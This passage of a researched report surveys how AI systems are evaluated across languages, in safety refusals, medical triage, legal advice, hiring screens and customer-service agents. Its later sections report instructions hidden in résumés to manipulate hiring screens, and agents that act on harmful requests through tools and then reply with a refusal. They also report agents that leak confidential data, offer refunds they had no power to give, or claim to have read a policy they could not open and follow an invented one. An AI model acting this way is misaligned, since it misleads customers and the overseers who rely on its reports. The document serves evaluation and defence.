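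For *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists correct machine translations of 165 English tasks. Some of the uncorrected translations were impossible to solve. In one, the right answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, but the machine translation had changed it to the Arabic for a lion cub, so an agent that worked out the correct code would have been marked wrong. The table shows average success rates for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the English tasks, the three models averaged 73.3%.

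| Language | Machine translation | After correction | Share of the gap to English that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.9% | 49.5% | 41% |
| German | 48.9% | 65.7% | 69% |
| Hindi | 34.2% | 62.0% | 71% |
| Korean | 33.7% | 62.0% | 71% |
| Portuguese | 48.3% | 62.2% | 56% |

Overall, correcting the tasks removed about 61% of the gap, so the machine translations had made these agents look far worse in Korean than they are. Some of the improvement may have come from the linguists moving tasks to local settings, which could have made a few of them easier despite efforts to keep the difficulty the same. Fixing clumsy phrasing mattered least. Correction changed whether Gemini got the task right for 41% of tasks flagged for phrasing, compared with 68% of those flagged for a mismatch between question and answer.

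Caciolai and colleagues, at Meta, translated a different set of tasks into ten languages with more safeguards, including a list of agreed translations for names and terms that recur within a task. All seven agents still scored 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English. For Claude Opus 4.7, the team had a language model compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same task to identify what had gone wrong. It attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to the grader. Human reviewers checked 140 of these verdicts and agreed with 91% of them.

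The share of failures attributed to translation depends heavily on which failures a team examines. Among tasks that the agent always solved in English and never in the other language, translation was at fault in about 55% and the agent in only 33%. A mistranslation usually makes every attempt fail, whereas an agent that is merely weaker in Hindi still succeeds sometimes, so a team that examined only these tasks would overestimate how often translation is at fault.

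Translation errors therefore accounted for roughly a third of the gap in one benchmark and three-fifths in the other, and a real weakness remained in both. These shares don't carry over directly to safety tests. A mistranslated agent task nearly always lowers the score, but a mistranslated harmful prompt can lower the attack success rate by becoming harmless, or raise it by becoming so odd that the model fails to recognise the danger. Machine translation barely changed ChatGPT's unsafe rate on MultiJail, so the overall effect may be small even if many individual prompts are mistranslated.

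### Whether good models make more datasets unnecessary

A sceptic could argue that the shortage of datasets no longer matters much, because the best models refuse harmful requests in any language. Qwen's rate of 0.6% or less in ten languages, including Amharic and Basque, supports this. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested harmful prompts with different parts in different languages, and GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of them in each of the nine arrangements. If safeguards work this well across languages, developers might do more good by improving general safety training than by paying for prompts in another 50 languages.

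Zhang and colleagues found that models which refused one category of MultiJail prompts generally refused the others. A sceptic could also argue, then, that a small test in each language might be enough, without hundreds of prompts for every harm. The pattern was weaker in XSafety, where it only just met the team's threshold.

The strongest evidence against the sceptic is in Yoruba, where Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 understood most requests and gave unsafe answers to 21% and 42% of them, respectively. Models may be slightly less safe even in Chinese, the best-covered language after English. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested had a slightly higher unsafe rate on Chinese data than on English data. The Chinese prompts might have been harder, though, and faulty prompts or grades could explain all of a gap this small.

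Training on more languages seems to help. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models preferred a reply that agreed with the user's opinion to one that disagreed or refused. The models wrote nothing themselves, so clumsy grammar couldn't affect the result. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers had trained them for many Asian languages, agreed with users about as often in languages with little text as in those with plenty. But in five languages that are almost absent from such training, including Khmer and Lao, Sarvam-M agreed 36 percentage points more often than in well-resourced ones. Some of this difference may be due to confusion, because a model that understood neither reply would choose roughly at random.

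Nearly all the good results come from prompts originally written in English, which is a deeper problem for the sceptic. These results show that a model refuses a familiar request in an unfamiliar language, but not how it handles a fraud that exists only in Ghana, or a suicidal message in Hausa, for which the audit described earlier found no labelled test material. Zhang and colleagues write that no existing multilingual safety dataset is fully native-authored, unambiguous and comparable across languages. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum also says that more work remains on harms that depend on culture.

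Without a valid test in Hausa, there is too little evidence to say whether a model is safe or dangerous in that language. A developer who claims that a model is safe in every language it supports is responsible for providing that evidence.

A developer could test whether a model is safe across low-resource languages without building a dataset for every one. It could choose 20 of them at random and pay for good native-authored tests in each. If the model did well in all 20, the developer could be 95% confident that it would fail in no more than about 14% of the languages in the group sampled. For the roughly 1,500 languages with easily accessible data, that could still mean failures in about 210, but it would be much stronger evidence than anyone has now. The languages have to be chosen at random because those that already have safety datasets tend to have more text and better-funded institutions,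 so good results there are likely to overstate how well the model does in the rest.

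## Medical triage and legal advice

A model has no reason to refuse a user who asks whether a headache is serious or whether a landlord can evict them, so an attack success rate can't show whether it handled the question well. The danger is a wrong answer, including one that would be right in another country. Under the MLCommons rules described earlier, health or legal advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if it is wrong. A test for these two uses needs correct answers, which depend on the user's location as well as the question.

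### From a symptom to a service

A woman in Bihar, India, who is eight months pregnant might type in Hindi, using Latin letters, that her head has hurt since yesterday and that she keeps having *aankhon ke aage andhera*, or "darkness before the eyes". Hindi speakers use the phrase for feeling faint, but also for shock or despair. Late in pregnancy, a headache with disturbed vision can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a blood pressure disorder that can lead to seizures, so she would need urgent care.

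The model has to identify the phrase as a symptom, assess its urgency, and direct her to a service that exists where she lives. In much of India, that could be the 102 ambulance line for pregnant women or the general 108 line. If the model recommends calling 911, the urgency is right but the advice is useless to her. If it recommends an appointment next week, it may have misread the phrase or underestimated the danger, and a tester who grades only the recommendation can't tell which.

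A benign control could use the same phrase in a message from a man whose shop has just failed. He may need sympathy but probably doesn't need emergency medical care.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only extracts the symptoms, and rules that clinicians can edit determine whether those symptoms amount to an emergency. This separation makes mistakes easier to trace, but the rules can't account for a symptom that the model missed.

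### The same symptoms in six languages

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient was 38 and had a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong ran each prompt 30 times, then repeated the test with an added sentence that placed the patient in the United States.

| Prompt language | Average severity (out of 10) | Sent to emergency room, no location given | Sent to emergency room, US location given |
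|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

The model assessed the symptoms as about equally severe in every language but recommended different services. When an English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate of emergency recommendations fell from 30% to 6.7%, and for Mumbai it fell to zero. When the model first translated the Japanese prompt into English, the rate was 36.7%, so it had evidently interpreted the Japanese correctly.

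Wong concludes that the model guesses the country from the language and then follows that country's customs, such as visiting a clinic first in Japan. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco would get advice meant for someone in India. Location clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because stating it should then have brought all six languages to about the same rate. With the location stated, the rates still ranged from 40% to 97%, with English the lowest.

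The experiment doesn't show which advice was right, because no doctors judged the answers. It also covers only one model and one patient, and no native speakers or medical professionals checked Wong's prompts. But an app developer could easily act on the finding by telling the model where the patient is or having it ask.

People may judge urgency more consistently across languages than models do. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses 100 crisis scenarios translated into 29 languages. In a small study, human assessors gave similar ratings whatever the language. Llama 3.2's ratings of a single scenario ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. Llama 3.2 is a small model that officially supports only eight languages, and machine translation may have introduced errors. The result is more relevant to aid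 groups that run small models on their own computers than to users of the leading chatbots.

### Real messages from mothers

The best recent evidence on triage comes from WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai et al., 2025) sampled 3,153 of them in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 used Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. A test written only in Devanagari would therefore not reflect how most of the Hindi messages were written.

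Annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell, using guidelines that medical experts helped write. The table shows how often, on average, the four best models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3) chose each label.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
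| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Khullar and colleagues emphasise that overall scores were lower for messages in Latin letters. But the models failed to flag about a third of emergencies whether the messages were in native scripts, Latin letters or English. The most dangerous mistake, calling an emergency a non-emergency, was more common in native scripts than in Latin letters. Most of the gap between scripts came from harmless messages that the models labelled as too vague or as emergencies. Labelling an emergency "too vague" may do no harm if the service asks a follow-up question within a minute, but it could be fatal if the message waits in a queue until Monday.

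Some of the missed emergencies were probably minor. Annotators were told to choose "emergency" when in doubt, and the models were instructed to treat headaches and back pain as emergencies. The labels are also less certain for individual languages. Two annotators agreed on 87.5% of a sample of 200 messages (kappa 0.74), but that sample had only 16 or 17 messages for each combination of language and script.

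The researchers estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at the charity. They multiplied the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014 by the share of messages in Latin letters and by the drop in the models' scores. The figure is not a forecast, because most of those people may never message a chatbot.

The reasons for the mistakes differed by language. A second model reviewed Qwen3-32B's reasoning to judge whether Qwen3-32B had understood the messages it mislabeled. It had understood 73% of those in Hindi but failed to understand 81% of those in Kannada. Better triage rules might therefore help Hindi speakers, but Kannada speakers need a model that can understand their messages.

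One attempted remedy raised the overall score but made triage more dangerous. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each message in a cleaned-up native script and reason about it before choosing a label. For messages in Latin letters, this raised the overall score (weighted F1) from 75.9 to 77.7 but lowered the share of emergencies caught from 64.3% to 51.7%. When the team used this step only for messages that the model had first labeled too vague, the score rose to 82.5 and the share of emergencies caught rose to 69.3%.

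### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Doctors call a missed emergency under-triage and a false alarm over-triage. Under-triage can kill the patient, while over-triage wastes money and fills emergency rooms. A combined accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

Some studies report under-triage and over-triage separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Their over-triage rates were much closer, at 5.3% and 7.3%. Most of Grok's extra mistakes were therefore under-triage, which is the more dangerous error. The study compared models rather than languages, but multilingual tests could use the same scoring.

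*MATRI* (2026), a test of a maternal health assistant in three languages, also counts both kinds of mistake. The assistant missed 31 of 270 emergencies (11.5%) and escalated 24 of 180 non-emergencies (13.3%). It caught 97% of cases that needed help immediately, but only 80% of those that needed it the same day. These figures pool the three languages, so the assistant could be much worse in one of them.

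A test set also contains far more emergencies than a real inbox. Of the test messages that *MATRI*'s assistant escalated, 90.9% were true emergencies. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, 2% of them emergencies, and the assistant makes mistakes at the same rates:

Emergencies caught = 200 × 88.5% = 177

False alarms = 9,800 × 13.3% ≈ 1,300

True emergencies among escalations = 177 ÷ (177 + 1,300) ≈ 12%

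If seven in eight alarms were false, nurses might soon respond to them less urgently. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than the test's non-emergencies, though. Three maternal health experts reviewed the 17 of 781 real queries that had triggered a fixed safety reply. Only four of the 17 were emergency escalations, and all four were justified. But because the review covered only flagged cases, it can't show whether there were emergencies among the other 764.

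*HerHealthEval* (2026) tests whether models understand the same women's health concern when it is expressed in different styles and languages. One model, which its developers had adapted with faulty risk labels, under-triaged nearly every urgent case in French and Arabic. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this, and its consistency score looked good because it kept giving the same wrong answer. A version trained on risk labels that were the same in every language no longer failed more often outside English.

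### What multilingual medical tests cover

Most medical tests don't measure triage. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) notes that the few earlier multilingual studies had a small number of cases, used multiple-choice exam questions, or didn't compare results by language. An exam question already gives the relevant symptoms in medical terms, so it doesn't test the hardest part of the Bihar example.

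This may explain why some results look reassuring. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports that models did about equally well on 4,917 cases in ten languages, including Turkish and Japanese. The researchers built the cases by putting standard translations of medical terms into templates. The study is good evidence that diagnostic knowledge carries over between well-resourced languages, but its cases don't resemble what patients write.

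Smaller studies often can't settle whether models perform worse in some languages. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared triage accuracy in English and Polish. GPT-5 got 93.1% right in English and 86.7% in Polish, and Llama 3.3 got 93.1% and 75.9%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The percentages imply only about 30 cases in each language, so GPT-5's gap amounts to one or two cases. A sample this small can't rule out a serious weakness in Polish.

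*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* tested models on untranslated Korean conversations from an emergency department. The models often overrated minor cases that mentioned bleeding, injury or pain. They underrated patients whose conversations left out important context, such as why another hospital had referred them. A dataset of complete case descriptions would not reveal this second problem.

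HealthBench, a large medical benchmark that doctors helped to write, has 453 prompts about when to send someone for emergency care. They are mostly in English, and Khullar and colleagues had to translate them for their test. The marking criteria are also in English. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that English answers to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish answers, and that translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish scores. This bias is in the opposite direction to the generous marks for Hindi and Arabic described earlier, so testers must measure the effect of the grader's language before they can correct for it. Some criteria also need new content, because a Japanese patient may need a different service from an American one.

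### One language, several legal systems

The answers to legal questions depend on location even more than the answers to medical ones. If a tenant writes in Spanish that their one-year lease is about to end and the landlord wants them out, whether they have to leave depends on where they live.

| Where the tenant lives | Usual answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | No. If the flat is their main home, they can normally stay for up to five years, or seven if the landlord is a company | A clause that lets the landlord take the flat back for close family |
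| Argentina | Yes, if they signed after a decree that took effect at the end of December 2023 | An earlier signing date, when the law set a three-year minimum |
| Texas, United States | Yes | A promise of renewal in the lease |
| California, United States | Often no, once they have lived there for a year, unless the landlord has a reason that state law accepts | The type of building and the city's own rules |

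All four tenants could send the same message, so a dataset that listed one correct answer for "Spanish" would be wrong for many of them. The joint test had the same problem with the expired copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem. When a message doesn't give a location, the right response is to ask for one or explain that the answer depends on it.

A model may guess the country from the tenant's vocabulary. Colombians often call rent *arriendo*, while people in Spain usually say *alquiler*. But a Colombian who has moved to Madrid will probably keep saying *arriendo*, and Spanish law protects them. Testers should therefore include questions from immigrants whose dialect suggests one country but who give an address in another.

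One country can also have several languages. A tenant in Barcelona might ask in Catalan, Spanish or Urdu, and the law is the same each time. A good test would ask the same question in several languages for each place. If the answers for Barcelona differ between Catalan and Urdu, the language is the likely cause. If the model gives a tenant in Dallas and a tenant in Madrid the same answer in Spanish, it has applied the wrong law to at least one of them.

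The correct legal answer can also depend on the date. Suppose two neighbours in Buenos Aires signed one-year leases, one in early December 2023 and the other in January 2024. A year later, the first could insist on staying for two more years, but the second could not. A model trained on older web pages would probably give both neighbours the answer that is correct only for the first.

Legal mistakes, like triage mistakes, can go in either direction. A tenant in Madrid who wrongly believes they must leave may give up four more years in their home, while one in Dallas who wrongly believes they can stay may end up in court, with an eviction on their record. Testers should count these two kinds of mistake separately and treat a mistake as more serious if the user can't undo it, as when they miss the deadline for an asylum claim.

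### Legal tests measure accuracy

*CrossLex* (2026) is one of the few tests of whether models confuse legal systems. It covers the law of China, California and Germany. In one task, a model applies the law of a single system. In another, it gives the outcome under all three systems for matching facts. A third checks whether the model assigns each conclusion to the right jurisdiction, since it could produce the correct German and Californian answers but swap them. The items include the correct citations, so testers can also check the legal basis for each answer.

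The sources for the three legal systems are in different languages, which makes a poor result on German law hard to interpret. The model may not know the law, or it may read German legal texts badly. Questions about Californian law in German, or German law in Chinese, would help separate these two explanations.

*From Query to Counsel* (2026) has the same difficulty. It presents JurisMA, a system trained on Chinese legal consultations, and reports that the system also beat other models on English and Korean legal questions. The paper treats the English questions as a test of transfer to another language, but they come from an American benchmark, so the law changed along with the language. Each run used only 50 of the English questions.

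These tests measure accuracy but not harm, so a wrong paragraph number and a missed deadline could lower a model's score equally, though only the missed deadline might lead to someone's deportation. Many of the questions also state the relevant facts clearly, whereas a tenant seeking advice may leave out the date of the lease because they don't know it matters.

### What adequate datasets would contain

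The two uses need similar ingredients, but different experts have to provide them.

| Ingredient | Medical triage | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Urgency and a suitable local service, based on the region's own protocols | Outcome, next step and deadline, based on the statutes and cases of that place |
| Date | When somebody last checked the protocol and phone numbers | When the events happened, and when somebody last checked the law |
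| Graders | Local doctors, nurses or midwives, with native speakers to explain idioms | Lawyers who practise in that place, with native speakers of the user's dialect |
| Language | Real messages with dialect, mixed languages and Latin letters | Everyday words for legal problems, in every language that many residents use |
| Benign controls | The same alarming words with a harmless meaning | Simple questions that a model should answer without sending the user to a lawyer |
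| Missing facts | Messages to which the right reply is a question about symptoms or location | Messages to which the right reply is a question about place or date |
| Scores | Under-triage, over-triage and wrong service, for each language | Rights wrongly given up, rights wrongly relied on and wrong legal system, for each language |

The number of emergencies in a test matters more than the total number of prompts for measuring how often a model misses them. If a model missed none of 59 independent emergencies in Telugu, a tester could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of emergencies like them. Real inboxes contain few emergencies, so a team has to search for them or write them, and measure false alarms on a separate sample of ordinary messages.

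Doctors and lawyers who know the dialect are scarce and expensive. Their answers go out of date faster than prompts about fraud or hate, because a ministry can change a phone number or a court can overturn a rule. A team that can't pay for regular checks should at least publish the date of each answer and withdraw those that have expired.

Privacy is another obstacle. The charity's messages are valuable because real mothers wrote them, but a message about a pregnancy in a small village may identify its sender even without a name. Invented messages are safer to publish but tend to be clearer than real ones. A reasonable compromise is to use the real messages for private testing and publish invented ones that resemble them.

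### The EU AI Act's high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The Act lists two of the four uses covered in this reference: emergency patient triage and hiring.

| Use | High-risk? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | Yes, for emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk because they are medical devices |
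| Legal advice to the public | No | Not applicable |
| Hiring screens | Yes, for recruitment and selection | 2 December 2027 |
| Customer service | Not as such | Not applicable |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates in July 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

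The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a chatbot as high-risk if it judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Legal tools are high-risk if they help a court, or a body that settles disputes out of court, to interpret the law or apply it to a case. Tools for lawyers and their clients are not high-risk, and neither is a chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and documents. Such a chatbot could still do serious harm, for example if it caused a tenant to miss a hearing.

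The classification depends on what the developer intends a system to do. A general chatbot that people ask about chest pain is therefore probably not an emergency triage system under the Act, though it may give the same advice to far more people.

Even for listed uses, the Act doesn't specify which languages a developer must test. It requires data that suit the geographical setting where the system will operate, and a regulator could reasonably take this to include the languages of a hospital's patients. Technical standards might make the duty more precise, but most don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality. A hospital in Brussels that buys a triage system before the other standards are ready would have to decide for itself whether to ask for test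 results in Arabic.

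## Hiring screens and customer service

Testers can't tell from one rejected application whether a hiring screen discriminates, because the applicant may have lacked the qualifications. They have to compare applications with each other. AI customer service agents can open accounts and pay refunds, so testers have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

### Paired applications

In a paired test, a hiring model receives two copies of the same application that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, a school or a language. The qualifications are identical, so a consistent difference in the results must come from that sign.

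Suppose a tester in India writes 200 job applications and makes two versions of each, changing only the surname. Readers associate one surname with a dominant caste and the other with the Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups that historically faced untouchability. The model judges all 400 versions separately.

| Verdict on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Shortlists both versions | 40 |
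| Shortlists only the dominant-caste version | 20 |
| Shortlists only the Scheduled Caste version | 5 |
| Rejects both versions | 135 |

Dominant-caste selection rate = (40 + 20) ÷ 200 = 30%

Scheduled Caste selection rate = (40 + 5) ÷ 200 = 22.5%

Selection-rate ratio = 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75

A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. A long-standing rule of thumb in the United States treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, so this model would fail. The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance, so the tester also needs the 25 pairs with different verdicts. If surnames made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

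Some tests compare scores instead of selection rates. A gap of two points out of 100 may change nothing if most applicants are far above the cut-off, but it could exclude many people if hundreds are close to it. Testers who report scores should also report how many applicants the gap would move across the cut-off.

### Caste, tribe and home town

A test built on US racial categories compares names that Americans associate with white, Black, Hispanic or Asian people. By those labels, both surnames in the example are Asian, and a Kikuyu and a Luo applicant in Nairobi are both Black. A model could treat these groups equally and still reject people because of their caste or tribe.

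| Difference | Example country | Possible sign in an application |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | India | A surname, or a scholarship for Scheduled Caste students |
| Tribe | Kenya | A surname such as Kamau (usually Kikuyu) or Otieno (usually Luo) |
| Region | Nigeria | The "state of origin" that many CVs list |
| Migration status | China | A rural household registration for someone who works in Shanghai |
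| Accent | Any country with recorded interviews | The applicant's voice |

Testers need local knowledge to choose details that indicate an applicant's background. An Indian reader can infer little about caste from the surname Kumar, and many Tamils use their father's name or an initial instead of a surname. A surname test in Tamil Nadu might find no bias only because the names didn't indicate caste. To test for accent bias, several speakers would have to record the same answer, and the tester would have to check whether the speech recogniser had garbled some of the recordings before the hiring model scored them.

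A résumé can still suggest an applicant's ethnicity and gender after the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) lists details that can suggest an applicant is a Tamil woman, such as speaking Tamil, performing classical Indian dance, cooking for a temple's food drives or designing henna patterns. Another of its lists includes captaining a university rugby team, sailing, and speaking French and Spanish. Pairs of résumés that differ in such details are realistic but harder to match. Captaining a team shows leadership, so it needs a counterpart such as the rank of sergeant in an ambulance brigade, which is on the Tamil list. The lists also rely on stereotypes, and many Tamil women do none of the activities on the Tamil list.

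### Little bias from names alone

The largest recent test of caste bias discussed here, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), found little or no bias based on names that suggested race or ethnicity, or on Indian surnames associated with protected castes. It tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in computing, law, health care, medicine and education. Fifteen experts checked the job descriptions and the résumés.

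Human recruiters may do worse, since Roy and colleagues cite field experiments that found discrimination in Indian private-sector hiring. But they also cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Different models or instructions could explain why the results conflict. An employer should test its own system rather than rely on either result. The 14 jobs also don't include domestic or factory work, where caste might matter more.

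*Invisible Filters* (2025) used transcripts of 100 British and 100 Indian job interviews. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest another gender, caste or region made no statistically significant difference to the scores. However, the British transcripts scored higher than the Indian ones, even after the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length and hedging.

This could mean that models prefer a British way of answering, but the British and Indian transcripts came from different people, and some answers may have been better. In a stronger test, Indian and British speakers would each express the same answer in their own way, and recruiters would confirm that the content matched. The evidence so far suggests that a name alone has little effect on many models, while how an applicant speaks or writes might matter more.

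These experiments mostly vary the applicant's identity, not the language of the application. To test language, an employer could submit the same CV in Hindi and English for a job that doesn't specifically require either language. If the job requires good English, a CV in English is relevant evidence, so the comparison no longer measures bias. The result might favour either language. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges scored Hindi answers higher than the same answers in English, and a hiring screen could make the same mistake with CVs.

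### Bias that the test creates

A badly designed paired test can show discrimination where there is none. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made 41,717 paired comparisons with 620 résumés and nine open models. Researchers commonly show a model two résumés at once and make it choose one. Here, that method produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. The paper attributes this ratio to the order of the résumés and the format of the answer.

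The order of résumés can create a gap between groups even when a model ignores the names. Suppose a model picks the first résumé in a pair 80% of the time. If the tester puts group A first in 75 of 100 pairs, the model will pick group A about 65 times and group B about 35 times, a B-to-A ratio of 0.54. If each group comes first equally often, the ratio is about 1.

Roy and colleagues also found that the order of the résumés changed which one a model picked. Testers should show every pair in both orders and allow the model to call a tie. They could also score each résumé separately. In Roy and colleagues' tests, scores generally distinguished levels of qualification better than a simple pass or fail.

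Applicants can also try to deceive a hiring screen by hiding an instruction in a résumé, such as an order to shortlist them. Roy and colleagues reduced the success rate of such instructions from about 96% to below 6% by clearly separating the résumé from the employer's rules and permissions. Similar measures reduced the success rate of unauthorised requests by the employer's staff from about 65% to 1%. A multilingual test should hide instructions in several languages, because a defence that works in English may miss the same instruction in Telugu.

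### Agents that act

An AI customer service agent can do harm before it writes anything to the customer. It might show a caller someone else's address, accept a false identity, or follow an instruction that a fraudster has planted in an email. Its final message may not show this. When governments' AI safety institutes tested agents in Hindi, the agents sometimes carried out a request with their tools and then replied with a refusal, so a grader who read only the reply would have judged the agent's behavior safe.

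Agents can also act on a misunderstanding. In Japanese, *kekkō desu* usually means "no, thank you" but can also mean "that's fine". An agent that misread the phrase might renew a subscription the customer had just declined to renew, while a chatbot would write an odd reply. Testers would need native speakers to write polite refusals and acceptances that use similar words, and would then need to check whether the account changed.

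Customers may also switch languages during a call. Someone might explain a problem in Marathi, read out an email address in English, and then pass the phone to a relative who speaks Hindi. Testers can tell whether the switch caused a failure only by running the same task with and without it. They should also place the switch at different points in the call, because an error during an identity check could be much more serious than one during the goodbyes.

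### The joint test of fraud and leaks

The institutes' third joint exercise is the broadest government test of these risks across languages so far. They published their first findings in July 2025 and the full report in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Two unnamed models worked as agents, with simulated tools for actions such as sending emails and moving money. About half the tasks concerned fraud and the other half leaks of sensitive information.

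In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful and the agent had to refuse. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as sending a document to a colleague who shares a name with someone else. The table shows overall pass rates in the four languages for which the report gives exact figures.

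| Language | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Swahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |

The report gives slightly inconsistent English figures for the larger model. Across all nine languages, the larger model passed roughly 33% to 57% of the tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger model. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so most of the differences in the table's first column could be due to chance.

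These failure rates of half or more overstate how often the agents behaved dangerously, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use a tool. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution. Agents also often passed without recognising the danger in a planted instruction. They treated it as ordinary text and copied it, which counted as a pass because they hadn't obeyed it.

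The results for harmful requests are easier to interpret. In Swahili, the larger model passed 39% of the requests about fraud and 21% of those about private information. The smaller model passed 19% of the fraud requests and none of the private information requests. Both models are now old, so current agents may do much better, but a bank that still runs a small open model should take the Swahili results seriously.

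Translating the agents' tools caused problems that chatbot tests don't have. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent couldn't find the customer. In a Hindi task, one agent translated the names into English and failed, while the other kept them in Hindi and succeeded. Kenya's institute wrote the only ten new tasks, and the rest came from public English benchmarks. The Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money but added no Indian frauds.

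The LLM judges were unreliable too. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a short official summary, reports that one judge disagreed with people on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified it as harmless.

Japan's results show why a judge's overall pass rate can mislead. People passed 44% of one model's answers to harmful requests in Japanese, while the judge passed 58%. When the danger was a planted instruction, people passed 58% and the judge passed 29%. The judge was too lenient in the first group and far too strict in the second, so its mistakes would largely cancel out in an overall rate.

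### Deliveries and refunds without an attacker

Korea's and Singapore's institutes then tested whether agents leak data when nobody is trying to steal it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks. In one, a customer whose laptop is late keeps asking who the supplier is and what it charges, which the agent must not reveal. In another, an internal risk flag changes how the agent must handle a refund, and the agent must not tell the customer about the flag.

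Each institute ran every task ten times per agent in its own test environment, which makes 720 runs. The table covers the six tasks Singapore designed. Three are about customer service, and the others are about new employees and meetings.

| Agent | Tested by | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 38.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| A | Korea | 41.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% |
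| B | Singapore | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
| B | Korea | 35.0% | 98.3% | 35.0% |
| C | Singapore | 50.0% | 55.0% | 23.3% |
| C | Korea | 43.3% | 47.5% | 26.7% |

In Singapore's runs of the late-laptop task, agents A and C met every requirement for task success, but their data handling was never fully safe. A benchmark that measured only task success would have given them a perfect score. Agent B was safe in almost every run, so it was possible to follow the safety rules.

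The exercise compared agents and test environments, not languages. Agent B's rate of fully correct runs differed by 23 points between the institutes on the same tasks. If one institute had tested only in Korean and the other only in English, they could easily have mistaken that gap for an effect of language. Testing both languages in the same environment would give a better comparison.

An earlier round with different models found mistakes that a customer might not notice. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a delivery agent that offered refunds it had no power to give. Another agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy, claimed to have read it, and followed one it had made up. The judge disagreed with people on 18% of the safety results they checked, compared with 6% or 7% for correctness. In Korea's runs, the weakest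 agent failed so early that 82% of the safety checks never applied. It got so little done that it had few chances to leak data, and a confused chatbot can look safe in a similar way.

### Phone calls in other languages

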